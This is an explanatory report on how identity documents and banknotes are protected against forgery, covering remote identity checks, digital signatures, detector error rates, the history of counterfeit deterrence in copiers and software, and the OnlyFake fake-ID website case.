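# Document Security Against AI-Generated Forgery

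## What a document check establishes

An identity document is a record in which an authority, the issuer, vouches for facts about one person, such as their name, date of birth and face, and often their right to drive or to cross a border. The verifier is whoever relies on the record, such as a border guard, a bank clerk or a piece of software. Issuers protect passports, driver's licences and identity cards with security features, properties that make an object hard to copy and easy to check. Most of these features are designed for a verifier who has the document in hand, but many checks are now done without it. Banks and similar firms are legally required to establish who their customers are, a duty called "know your customer" (KYC). Many of them, like many other online services, accept a document photograph, a picture of the document that the customer sends instead of the original. An image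 generator can now make a convincing picture of a passport in minutes, even for a person with no training in printing or design.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, lists cases of forgery with generative AI. It cites OnlyFake, a site that sold fake document photographs, and a 2024 alert from the US Treasury's financial-crime unit about criminals who used generative AI to alter or fabricate driver's licences for bank and loan fraud. It also cites a 2025 public demonstration in Bengaluru that produced realistic replicas of two Indian identity cards. The survey acknowledges that these reports vary in how much they document, and neither the alert nor the demonstration shows how often banks accepted the forgeries.

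### Genuine, unaltered, and the holder's own

A verifier wants to know whether a document is genuine, whether it has been altered since it was issued, and whether it belongs to the person presenting it. A document can fail any one of these tests and pass the other two. A home-printed licence that a student buys with their own name and photo on it is a counterfeit, because no licensing office issued it, even though the face matches and the card has not been altered. If a nineteen-year-old changes a digit of the birth year on their own real licence, the card is genuine and belongs to them, but the date is false. A thief who opens an account with the licence of a similar-looking stranger presents a genuine, unaltered card that belongs to someone else.

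The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which publishes the common design standard for North American licences, sorts the threats in much the same way, listing counterfeiting, falsification and misuse (AAMVA, 2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds the same questions into identity proofing, the process of establishing that an applicant is who they claim to be. In NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), "validation" includes confirming that the evidence is neither forged nor altered, while "verification" confirms that the applicant is its rightful owner. The link between a document and the one person entitled to use it is called its holder binding.

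Better checks of whether a document is genuine do not help establish holder binding, which is whether the document belongs to the person presenting it. The Council of the European Union's *PRADO Glossary* (2022) defines impostors as always using genuine documents, so improving the hologram will not help catch them. The Council therefore advises people who check documents to start by comparing the picture with the holder, before they look at watermarks or security threads.

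Some frauds are hard to classify under this scheme. If a thief steals blank cards from the issuer and prints a false identity on them, AAMVA counts this as misuse of an original document and the Council counts it as a false document. A verifier faces a harder problem when an office issues a genuine licence to the wrong person because the applicant brought a forged birth certificate or bribed an employee. The fraud happens before the card is made, so no test of the card can detect it.

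Counterfeiting and alteration are even harder to tell apart when the check relies on an image. On a physical card, the wrong plastic is evidence of counterfeiting, while a damaged laminate or an erased background is evidence of alteration. An image file contains only pixels, whether a model generated the whole passport or someone changed the birth date in a photograph of a real one, and the edit may not have damaged anything. Generative tools also affect holder binding. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a deepfake video that impersonates the person portrayed on a stolen driver's licence.

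### Three levels of inspection

Issuers plan for checks of different depth. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2025), in the REAL ID rules that state licences must meet before federal agencies will accept them, requires features for three levels of inspection:

- Level 1 is a quick look and feel at the point of use, without tools.
- Level 2 is an examination by trained inspectors with simple equipment. AAMVA's *Design Principles and Guidelines for Secure DLID Cards* gives an ultraviolet lamp, a magnifying glass and a scanner as examples.
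- Level 3 is the work of forensic specialists, who can look for things such as taggants, materials hidden inside the card that only special equipment detects.

The same rules forbid card features that people could reproduce with technologies in common public use. This requirement does not limit how easily the public can reproduce a picture of the card, which was a reasonable omission when verifiers were expected to hold the card itself.

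### One licence, from the hand to a photograph

The Virginia driver's licence shows what a check loses when the verifier doesn't have the card in hand. According to the state's motor vehicle department, Virginia DMV, the back carries the holder's date of birth in clear, raised, laser-engraved characters, which a verifier can feel with a thumb and see by tilting the card in the light. The front repeats the expiry date and the holder's name in print so small that an inspector needs a tenfold magnifier to read it. The state seal and other designs light up under an ultraviolet lamp. A forger has to have prepared for all of these checks.

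When the holder shows the same card to an agent over live video, the agent can't feel it. NIST accordingly accepts visual and tactile inspection on site but only visual inspection remotely. Raised features show up as a glint at best, and the agent can't check the ultraviolet response unless the applicant has an ultraviolet lamp.

Fine print is mostly lost over video as well. A licence is about 86 millimetres wide, so if it fills a frame 1,280 pixels across, each millimetre gets some 15 pixels. Microprint, which AAMVA defines as no more than 0.3 millimetres high, gets four or five, which is too few to read reliably even before the video link compresses the picture. The agent can still check how the card responds to tilt by asking the applicant to turn it and watching whether the engraving catches the light or, on a card such as Maryland's, whether one image gives way to another. Maryland MVA's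 *New Secure Card Features* describes this "changeable laser image", in which two or more pictures occupy the same spot. The agent can also choose when to ask, so the applicant cannot know in advance exactly which view to supply.

With a single uploaded photograph, the verifier also loses the ability to tilt the document. One exposure records one angle under one light, so an optically variable feature (a hologram, a colour-shifting ink, or anything else whose appearance changes with the viewing angle) becomes a fixed patch of colour. The sender, rather than the verifier, chooses the moment and the view. Fine print may become legible again, since a phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide gives the same 0.3-millimetre letters about 14 pixels, enough to read if the focus is good. But legible letters in a photograph are weak evidence that a document is genuine, because microprint is hard to print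 on a card, while a forger working in an image file only has to arrange the pixels.

So the verifier can examine only the layout, typefaces, portrait, data, and any traces a real camera left in the picture. Software can examine those traces and test the data. NIST requires the software to compare any barcode with the printed text, and the service to check the applicant's main details against the issuer's records or another reliable source. These data checks help establish whether such a person and such a licence exist. They do not show that the sender has the licence, because somebody who has copied the details of a real one will pass them.

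### Hashes and digital signatures

If the barcode on the back of a North American driver's licence matches the front, the data are consistent, but they may not have come from the issuer. AAMVA requires issuers to leave the standard barcode data unencrypted so that any scanner can read them, and a careful forger can make the two sides match. A match would be much stronger evidence that the issuer made the card if the barcode also contained something that only the issuer could have computed.

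A digital signature usually starts from a hash. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns data of any length into a number of set length, often 256 binary digits. The same data always give the same number. Changing even one letter of a name produces a very different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data that give a chosen number. A hash can therefore identify the data, but it doesn't prevent forgery by itself, because a forger who changes the data can also compute the new hash.

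The signature adds a secret, the issuer's private key. The issuer guards this key and publishes a mathematically linked public key. It combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. In a toy example of RSA, one widely used method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash of the licence data is 4, the issuer raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The verifier raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If a forger changes the birth date and the hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. The forger would need the private key to compute the new signature, 14. Anyone can work out the private key here because 33 is easy to factor. Real RSA keys use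 numbers of more than 600 digits, and no known method on existing computers can recover the private key from a public key of that size.

Skill at making images does not help a forger sign false data, because the private key never appears on the card and a model could not learn it even from every licence ever issued. A forger can copy a signed barcode exactly, and the copy will pass, but only with the original holder's data. Under NIST's definition, a signature protects authenticity and integrity but does not protect against replay, the reuse of a genuine signed record by someone else. A valid signature therefore shows that the data it covers is genuine and unaltered, but not that the document belongs to the person presenting it (holder binding). That assurance depends on the issuer keeping its private key secret and the verifier having the right public key.

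Some issuers already include signed data in their documents. The Council's glossary describes a visible digital seal, which is a signed two-dimensional barcode for paper documents, and the chips in modern passports also carry signed data. But the verifier has to run the check on the signed data itself, and a photograph of a passport's main page does not include the contents of its chip, even if the passport is genuine.

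### Attacks on the camera and around it

Without a signature to check, a remote verifier has to judge images, and an attacker can supply false ones in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows something false to a genuine camera, such as a printed copy of a licence, a licence on a screen, or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images into the checking system without using its camera. A photograph of a screen or a print tends to show interference patterns or printing dots, while an injected image, as Das and colleagues point out, may contain no trace of any physical object. If a service accepts file uploads, a forger has no camera to bypass and can use the same form as an honest customer. Live capture, which makes the applicant photograph the document during the session, makes attacks harder. NIST requires it for automated document checks but still considers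 every type of remote identity proofing vulnerable to injection in some way.

Testers describe a document detector with two error rates that researchers borrowed from ISO (2023), the international standard for testing how well biometric systems detect presentation attacks. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine documents that it rejects as attacks.

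In a hypothetical test of 100 genuine licences, 20 printed copies and 20 copies on a screen, the software rejects 4 of the genuine licences, a BPCER of 4%. It accepts 1 printed copy and 6 screen copies, an APCER of 5% for prints and 30% for screens. Pooling the 40 attacks gives 17.5%, which hides the weakness against screen copies. The handbook chapter *ISO/IEC 30107 Series* therefore recommends that banks ask vendors for a separate figure for each type of attack. The vendor could tighten the threshold until only 2 screen copies get through, but the software might then reject 12 genuine licences instead of 4. Because of this trade-off, which VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* also stresses, APCER and BPCER are each almost meaningless without the other.

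NIST allows automated document checks to accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. If 10,000 people apply to a service and 100 of them send forgeries, software at those limits accepts 10 forgeries and rejects 990 honest applicants. Only about one in twelve rejected applicants is a forger. Tightening the threshold rejects more honest applicants, and a firm that loses customers this way has a commercial reason to loosen it. Detectors can also do much worse on forgeries they were not built for. The strongest public models that Das and colleagues tested on synthetic identity cards had APCERs above 25%, meaning they accepted more than a quarter of the forgeries as genuine.

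An APCER describes a single attempt, but a forger with a generator can easily make more. At an APCER of 10%, a forger who makes five independent attempts has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, because software that spots a flaw in one image may spot it in the next. Services can also limit resubmissions, but where they don't, the APCER understates the forger's chances.

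## Banknotes after the colour copier

Cheap, convincing copies became a problem for banknotes decades before they did for identity documents. Offices bought colour copiers in the 1980s and households bought scanners and inkjet printers in the 1990s, which let people with no training reproduce a note in full colour. Counterfeiting dollars had previously required a skilled trade. In 1991 the US authorities found about $102 million in counterfeit notes, most of it before anyone had spent it. About 90% came from lithography, ordinary commercial printing from flat plates, which takes skill, special equipment and supplies that few firms sell.

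The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied the threat from copiers in 1985 and 1987, and again in *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). Its 1993 committee worried most about the "casual counterfeiter", who has no printing skill and makes a few notes because the equipment is available. According to the report, copiers and computer printers accounted for only $6 million to $8 million of the counterfeits found in 1992, but the amount had been doubling every year. The committee calculated that the total would reach $1.6 billion to $2 billion by 2000 if the doubling continued, though it expected the government to act long before then.

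Nothing close to that happened. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, puts the counterfeits passed in the United States in fiscal year 2000 at $39.7 million, counting all methods of production. Passed notes are those that somebody accepted as real, so the figure leaves out notes that police seized before use, but the gap is still very large.

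### What a copier leaves out

A colour copier shines light on a sheet, records the reflection at one fixed angle, and puts a flat layer of toner on whatever paper is in the tray. Most banknote security features depend on something this process leaves out. A forger can also simulate a feature, which means taking an extra step to imitate it by other means. Many features that no copier can reproduce are fairly easy to simulate.

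Intaglio printing leaves raised ink that can be felt with a fingertip. The printer cuts the design into a metal plate as fine grooves, fills them with stiff ink, wipes the surface clean and presses the plate into the paper at 7,500 to 15,000 pounds per square inch. The ink ends up about a fiftieth of a millimetre thick. Copier toner and lithographic ink lie much flatter, so touch can reveal both kinds of counterfeit. Intaglio also prints sharper lines. When the National Research Council magnified Alexander Hamilton's eye on three $10 notes, the genuine one had crisp lines with ink feathering along the paper fibres, the photocopy had lost detail and showed loose particles of toner, and the lithographic counterfeit fell in between. The raised print wears down as a note circulates, and a cashier needs some experience to notice that it is missing.

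A watermark is a picture made by varying the thickness or density of the paper, and it appears when light shines through the sheet. A copier works with reflected light, so the picture doesn't appear in the copy. A printing press can't reproduce it either, because it only adds ink to the surface. Forgers can imitate a watermark with a faint printed image, but a detailed design is difficult to imitate well.

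Watermarks also help against "raising", in which a forger removes the ink from a low-value note and prints a higher value on the same paper. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) describes a woman who pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 over two years by turning $5 bills into $50s and $100s on a home printer. Her notes were printed on genuine paper, so a cashier who relied on its feel would have accepted them. If each denomination has its own watermark, holding the note up to the light exposes the change.

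The security thread works by the same principle. It is a strip of metal-coated plastic, 1.4 to 1.8 millimetres wide in the dollars of the early 1990s, which the papermaker buries inside the sheet. The strip carries the letters "USA" and the denomination, readable only with light behind the note. A photocopy has no thread. A more patient forger can draw a pale line or paste in a strip, and the committee examined one counterfeit with a lettered imitation thread that was not fully convincing. A weakness in practice was that most people didn't know the thread was there.

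Microprinting defeats only copiers whose resolution is too low to reproduce it. From 1990 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which makes US notes, printed "THE UNITED STATES OF AMERICA" around the portrait in a line 0.15 to 0.18 millimetres wide. A machine that samples 300 dots per inch gets about two dots across that line, and the letters blur. At 1,200 dots per inch it gets seven or eight, and the letters are legible. Intaglio presses could not print the letters any smaller, so the committee expected microprinting to give only temporary protection. The same problem affects moiré patterns, very fine lines that turn into visible ripples when a machine samples them too coarsely. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006), a summary of research at the University of Cambridge, reports that by 2006 these patterns no longer worked against high-resolution equipment.

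Colour-shifting ink helps protect banknotes from copying because its colour changes with the viewing angle, while a copier scans at a fixed angle. The ink contains tiny flakes made of thin layers, including a transparent layer, often magnesium fluoride, above a layer of aluminium. Some light reflects from the top of the transparent layer and some from the aluminium below, and the two reflections reinforce each other only at certain wavelengths. To a good approximation, these wavelengths satisfy 2 n d cos θ = m λ, where n is the transparent layer's refractive index, d its thickness, θ the angle of the light inside it, λ the wavelength and m a whole number.

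A typical magnesium fluoride layer in colour-shifting ink is 400 nanometres thick and has a refractive index of about 1.38. Viewed straight on, its second-order reflection peaks at 552 nanometres, which is green. At a viewing angle of 45 degrees, the light bends to about 31 degrees inside the layer and the peak moves to 474 nanometres, which is blue. A photocopy stays the same colour when tilted. Metallic inks can imitate the sheen but not the colour change. Manufacturers have to build up the layers in a vacuum, and in 1993 the ink cost about a hundred times as much as ordinary intaglio ink.

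The committee preferred colour-shifting ink to holograms, which at the time did not survive folding well and which even semi-professional forgers could simulate. But it noted that the ink works only if people tilt their notes. The National Research Council returned to this point in a later study, *Is That Real?*, writing that a design has to let the general public tell genuine notes from counterfeits quickly and consistently.

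### The 1996 dollar and the inkjet printer

In March 1996 the Treasury issued a new $100 note, the first major change to the design of US currency in nearly 70 years. It had a watermark, which the Council had recommended since before the 1993 study, and a numeral in colour-shifting ink. Lower denominations followed, and a second redesign with background colours began with the $20 note in 2003. The government did not recall the old notes, so people still accepted them and forgers could keep imitating the weaker design. A report to Congress, summarised by USINFO (2003), found that counterfeits made up a much smaller share of the new notes than of the old ones at Federal Reserve Banks.

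Over the same years, digital equipment displaced the printing press in American counterfeiting. The U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006) counts the counterfeiting operations that the Secret Service shut down in the United States:

| Fiscal year | Operations shut down | Using digital equipment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 153 | 29 | 18.9% |
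| 2004 | 469 | 453 | 96.6% |
| 2005 | 611 | 598 | 98% |

The share of counterfeit notes made digitally also rose, but not as far. A Secret Service official quoted in Route Fifty's *Secret Service stays on the trail of funny money* (2006) said it had gone from under 1% to over 50% in ten years, and Nextgov reports that digitally made notes accounted for nearly 60% of the value recovered in the United States in a later year. The difference is probably due to scale, since someone with an inkjet printer makes a few notes at a time, while one offset press can print a great many. Traditional printing also remained more common abroad, partly because it produced better forgeries.

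The technology reached amateurs, as the committee had feared, but counterfeits became rarer relative to genuine money. Judson finds that the value of counterfeits passed in the United States rose about two and a half times between fiscal years 2000 and 2023, to $102 million, while the total value of dollars in circulation more than quadrupled. Among $100 notes that the Federal Reserve processed, suspected counterfeits fell from 56.7 per million in 1996 to 7.6 per million in 2023.

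Judson estimates how many counterfeits are in circulation at any moment by multiplying the amount found each year by the average time a counterfeit survives. The Secret Service received $76 million in counterfeit $100 notes in fiscal year 2023. If each lasted a month, about $6 million was circulating at any time, and if each lasted three months, $19 million. Investigators report that counterfeits rarely survive more than a couple of transactions, which favours the lower figure. For all denominations, Judson's likeliest estimate is one counterfeit in about 80,000 notes in the United States, with an upper bound of one in 40,000. In 2006, the Treasury estimated one in 10,000.

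Judson attributes the decline at least partly to better notes and public education, but cannot separate these from other causes. The quality of the counterfeits supports that explanation. Nearly 90% of counterfeit notes of $20 or less are low quality, typically made on inkjet printers or copiers with little or no attempt to simulate the security features. They succeed only when the person taking them barely looks. Some shops can detect counterfeits but tell their staff not to challenge customers, because a fight at the till would cost more than the note is worth.

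### The supernote

Some forgers can afford the expensive printing that stops others. In 1996 the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, warned that certain foreign counterfeiters were producing notes harder to detect than any before. The best-known example is the "supernote", a counterfeit $100 bill. Its makers used specially made paper and intaglio and typographic printing similar to the US government's own, so the usual test of feeling the ink and paper is much less useful.

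The United States accused North Korea of making the supernotes. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency* (2007) put the value of supernotes of North Korean origin found in circulation at $45 million or more, and noted that Pyongyang denied any part in counterfeiting. A later summary by the Service, reproduced in North Korean Economy Watch's *CRS report on DPRK counterfeiting* (2009), was more cautious about who printed them. It treats as confirmed only that North Korea passed such notes in various countries, and reports that some observers and other governments doubted the country could make notes of that quality.

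Some of the evidence for the accusation came from defectors. The Korea Policy Institute argues that their accounts are often hearsay or turn out to be dubious, and quotes a Congressional Research Service analyst who had the same concern. Hall (2008), in *Mysterious $100 supernote counterfeit bills appear across world*, reported that a ten-month investigation by McClatchy Newspapers also raised questions about the US charges. However, the Congressional Research Service's *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency* (2009) records that in 2007, during talks over its nuclear programme, Pyongyang promised to punish the counterfeiters and destroy their equipment. The promise suggests that North Korea had counterfeiters, but it was part of a diplomatic settlement and doesn't prove it. The evidence that North Korea distributed supernotes is much stronger than the evidence that it printed them.

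Whoever printed the supernotes had obtained an intaglio press, suitable inks and special paper, which keep most amateurs out. Machines could still detect the notes. According to the Treasury, defects and other features let Federal Reserve cash offices and other financial institutions detect them consistently, and in volume they were a much smaller threat than offset and digital counterfeits. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) rates each security feature separately for each class of counterfeiter, because a feature's value as a deterrent depends on the forger's technology.

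The 1993 committee thought one scheme could defeat even a determined professional counterfeiter. The papermaker would mix short pieces of optical fibre into the pulp, where they would settle in a random pattern that differs for every note. A machine would light up the fibres and record where their ends glow. The issuer would then digitally sign a description of that pattern and print the signature on the note, so that anyone with a reader could check it against the fibres.

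A copied note would fail this check, unlike a copied barcode, because the forger would also have to reproduce a random arrangement of fibres inside the sheet. In trials, machines read these patterns fast enough to check more than 40 notes a second. But every till would have needed a reader, and in 1993 no known currency used the system.

### Checks inside copiers and software

Copying equipment can also be made to refuse banknotes. By 1993 one manufacturer had built this into its latest colour copiers. According to the National Research Council, the machine compared the sheet with stored samples, reportedly four from each of eight currencies, and printed a black or blank page if it found a match. It could also be set to shut down until a repairer reset it. The Council's committee praised the idea but doubted that it would last, since technically skilled people would find ways around any fixed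 detection rule, and customers would not buy a copier that refused legitimate work. It suggested that countries agree on one distinctive mark for all their notes, so that copiers would not need to store every design.

By 2002, many newer banknotes carried a pattern that copiers could recognise. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, described it that year in *The EURion Constellation* as five circles, each a millimetre across, usually printed in yellow but often in green or orange. Copiers search for the circles and refuse to copy the sheet if they are in the right arrangement. Designers can hide the pattern in a note's artwork, for example among other small shapes, and most people never notice it.

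A separate system covers personal computers. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a way to deter counterfeiting with home equipment. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says the resulting Counterfeit Deterrence System prevents computers and digital imaging tools from capturing or reproducing the image of a protected note. Manufacturers adopt it voluntarily, and the group states that the system does not track users. According to Currency News, a trade publication, a digital watermark is central to the system. This is a signal hidden in the note's artwork that software can recognise. The watermark comes from Digimarc, whose contract with the central banks runs to the end of 2029.

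Adobe is the best-documented participant. Photoshop has included the system since October 2003, and Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* confirms that the program will not open detailed images of banknotes. The full list of participants is not public. A Federal Reserve spokeswoman told Route Fifty, for *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), that confidentiality agreements prevented her from saying how many vendors used the technology. The central banks gave the technology to the industry free of charge.

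Murdoch found that some minor changes to an image stopped the system from recognising it, even though the central banks had not published how the detection works. The system also blocks lawful work. *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it* is a complaint by Ripps on Adobe's user forum that the 2026 version refused to open a picture of currency, although US law permits such pictures if they meet conditions on size.

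The central banks have not published a measurement of how many counterfeits the system prevents. The digital share of US counterfeits kept rising after 2004, so the system did not end home printing, although there might have been more without it. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the system as one of several layers of protection, alongside the features that people check themselves. Image generators that refuse certain requests or mark their output also have a check built into the tool, and this approach similarly depends on which makers take part.

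### Euro counterfeits and image generators

The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that authorities withdrew 444,000 counterfeits in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation, one of the lowest rates since the launch of the euro. In 2024 they withdrew 554,000, or 18 per million, according to Eunews' *False euros on the rise* (2025).

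The trend over several years is less smooth. *Over 250,000 counterfeit banknotes withdrawn from circulation* (The Brussels Times, 2019) reports that authorities withdrew 251,000 counterfeits in the first half of 2019, when just over 22 billion genuine notes were in circulation. At that pace, the annual rate would have been about 23 per million. Numbers fell to exceptionally low levels after the pandemic, then climbed from 2021 to 2024. Mitchell's *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse* notes that the rise ended in 2025.

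The euro rate of 14 per million, about one in 71,000, is based on all the counterfeits withdrawn during a year. Judson's estimate of one in 80,000 for dollars is based on those circulating at one moment, so the two rates are not comparable, although they look similar.

Germany's central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank, withdrew around 30,000 counterfeits in the first half of 2026, a drop of 4.3%, but the number of counterfeit €100 notes rose by 61%, according to Central Banking's *Germany sees surge in €100 fakes amid overall counterfeit decline* (2026). A rise in one denomination in one country could come from a single new source, and the totals do not separate notes made with the help of AI from other counterfeits. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* (2026) reports that most counterfeit notes are still easy to identify on careful inspection.

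Image generators will probably not change banknote counterfeiting much. Genuine notes of one denomination and series are nearly identical apart from their serial numbers, so a counterfeiter has never needed to invent a picture. A scan of a real note is already at least as accurate as anything a model would draw. A forger might use a generator to avoid Photoshop's block on banknote images, but that would only allow what anyone with a scanner could do before 2003. Identity documents are different because each has its own face, name and number. A forger has to create a new version that fits the design, and an image generator does most of that work.

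A counterfeit banknote must also be a physical object. An inkjet printer lays the image flat on ordinary paper, without a thread, a true watermark or ink that changes colour, whatever software produced the image. Machines are a further obstacle, since the European Central Bank says that the models that pass its tests reliably identify counterfeits. Some machines are less strict, and the 1993 committee noted that a strip of metal in the right place could get past simple readers that checked only for the security thread.

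Repeated inspection also makes counterfeiting harder. If each person who handles a poor counterfeit has an even chance of spotting it, only about 3% of these notes get past five people. The forger has usually been paid by then, but nobody reimburses the person left holding the note, so each recipient has a reason to check it. A photograph of a document, by contrast, normally has to pass only one check.

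AI could still help with the physical work, for example by advising a beginner on materials or how to run a press. In 2006 the Treasury similarly predicted that computer-controlled presses would allow high-quality printing with little training and that the internet would spread the know-how. Judson estimates that counterfeits in the United States are now at most a quarter as common as they were then, although the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had to keep improving the notes and teaching people how to check them.

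## OnlyFake and the sale of fake document photographs

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of identity documents that did not exist. From about 2021 to 2024, a customer could choose a passport or driver's licence, enter a name and date of birth, pay about $15 in cryptocurrency and receive an image of the document. The image could look like a snapshot of a card lying on a table or carpet. The site's Ukrainian creator, Yuriy Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026.

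### From a week's work to two minutes

Nazarenko first forged documents by hand. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), an interview published that November, describes him editing passport scans in Photoshop in his grandfather's flat, sometimes for more than 12 hours at a stretch. One high-quality fake could take up to a week. He then made templates, which were faster but still slow to fill in, and later a website that inserted each customer's details automatically. He added generative AI once it became widely available.

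Indra (2025), in *Chasing OnlyFake*, had already pieced together much the same sequence from forum posts and archived web pages. Indra works for Resistant AI, which sells software for detecting forged documents. The seller's forum accounts date from the second half of 2020. By August 2021 a predecessor site was selling templates for passports, licences, utility bills and payment cards. The seller renamed it OnlyFake in 2022 and changed little else. In 2023 a new version let customers create documents in batches from a spreadsheet, with generated portraits and signatures.

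The news site 404 Media exposed OnlyFake in February 2024. For its article *Inside the Underground Site Where 'Neural Networks' Churn Out Fake IDs*, a reporter generated an image of a California licence lying on a fluffy carpet. Another fake, which the podcast Lock and Code described as a British passport in the name of "David Creeks", passed the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. Biometric Update noted that the reporter had the document in less than two minutes.

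The site went offline within days, but Indra found it working again at its original address by mid-April. In May and June 2024, undercover FBI agents bought five documents from it, including a US passport and a Social Security card, according to Frank on Fraud's summary of the indictment, *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*. Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025.

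According to *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Nazarenko pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. The office described the charges as among the first for digital fake identification documents. In June the judge sentenced him to the time he had already served, and prosecutors dropped the six other counts, according to court papers cited in *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

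The public figures on the size of OnlyFake's business are hard to reconcile. Prosecutors say the site produced 10,000 documents or more and took in hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, yet the $1.2 million forfeiture is supposed to represent its proceeds. At the full price of $15, 10,000 documents would bring in only $150,000. Either the site made many more documents than prosecutors counted, or it earned money in other ways, such as by selling templates. Customers paid in cryptocurrency, so exchange rates may also explain part of the gap. The owner claimed to 404 Media that the site could make up to 20,000 documents a day, which is twice the prosecutors' minimum count for its total output.

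### A picture with no card behind it

A customer could choose to have the document look like a flat scan or a photograph taken on a surface such as a table. Cox mentions sofas, carpets and desks. The domestic background helps the forger because many services ask for a photograph of the card, and a carpet behind it suggests that somebody photographed a physical card with a phone.

OnlyFake imitated the features that a service can examine in an uploaded photograph of a document, including barcodes and the machine-readable zone, the block of characters at the foot of a passport's main page. Software that only compared these with the printed text would find nothing wrong. The fakes were still pictures, so they did not need working holograms.

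A customer who had bought only a picture would have no document to hand over at a bank counter. Even if the customer printed it on a plastic card, the card would lack a genuine licence's raised lettering, ultraviolet ink and images that change when tilted. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, points out that real documents combine several printing methods, each of which leaves its own texture. Iridescent ink, for example, has a grainy glitter even in ordinary light. A customer with only a still picture also could not tilt a document to show these effects over live video.

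The seller knew the product could pass online checks. Indra found that some of the early forum accounts had also offered documents printed on plastic or paper. After the relaunch, a disclaimer told anyone who wanted to make a plastic card to leave the site, according to Biometric Update's *Au10tix researchers discover relaunched fake ID generation site OnlyFake*. It limited the images to films, television and "web illustrations (online account verification)". It also forbade fraud, although verifying an account with an invented document is the fraud that banks worry about.

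### How much of the work AI did

OnlyFake appears to have used AI less than it suggested when it advertised "neural networks" and announced that the era of making documents in Photoshop was ending. Resistant AI's *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud* points out that 404 Media, in its original investigation, reported seeing no evidence of generative AI tools. Resistant AI concluded that the site placed text, a portrait and a signature over a stored template, and that AI probably produced only some of the portraits and signatures. In its FAQ, OnlyFake refused to let customers download the layered Photoshop file because they could then steal the templates, which supports this conclusion.

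Vinogradov, who also tested public image generators, reached a similar view of OnlyFake. He considers it plausible that such services rely mainly on templates and ordinary editing, and use AI to help with portraits, signatures and blending backgrounds. He inferred this from public samples and comparisons with similar services, without access to the software.

Nazarenko did have that access, and his account mostly agrees. He describes templates first, then automatic filling, then AI. In *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН*, a Russian summary of the interview, Antipov (2026) specifies that neural networks made the faces and backgrounds. Nazarenko had a commercial reason to exaggerate AI's role while selling the service, so his more modest description after prison is probably more reliable. Neither account shows how many documents contained a generated face, and customers could also upload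 their own photos. In the test Biometric Update describes, the reporter used a photo from a passport.

The AI label spread anyway. In *'OnlyFake' Website Operator Cops To $1.2M ID Fraud Scheme*, Brush (2026) paraphrases prosecutors as calling the website "artificial intelligence-driven", although the prosecutors' press release does not mention AI. Das and colleagues refer to more than 10,000 "AI-generated documents", which is misleading if the layout, emblems and lettering came from templates.

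The distinction affects which defences would have worked. An image generator that refuses to draw passports would not have stopped a business built on stored templates. Software that looks for signs of AI generation might find them in the portrait or the background but not in the rest of the document, and would find none if the customer uploaded a real photo. But templates also make a forger's documents resemble one another. Resistant AI recommends comparing incoming images with one another, since documents made in bulk can share backgrounds, lighting and lens geometry. A bank that checks each application separately would miss these similarities.

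### What customers did with the pictures

The guilty plea establishes that Nazarenko conspired to commit identification-document fraud. Prosecutors said that his products let people get around KYC checks and launder money, but their announcement includes no customer or bank names and no count of accounts opened with the fakes. The dropped charges never went to trial. According to Frank on Fraud's account of the indictment, a customer service representative advised an undercover agent on getting past checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. That is good evidence of what the sellers intended, but not of how often their customers succeeded.

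The best evidence that OnlyFake's images were used successfully is 404 Media's own test at OKX. The test covered one document at one exchange, and the parties disagreed about why it succeeded. The chief technology officer of Jumio, which reportedly supplied some of OKX's security, blamed the exchange's infrastructure. According to Antipov, former OKX employees later said the exchange tightened its checks after the test.

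Indra counted more than 50 companies, most of them in cryptocurrency and financial services, whose checks OnlyFake's customers had allegedly passed. The list comes from screenshots of verified accounts that customers sent to the seller, who posted them as proof of quality. Some of the screenshots may be genuine, but a forger's advertisements are weak evidence. The posts could still do harm by showing other customers which companies to try.

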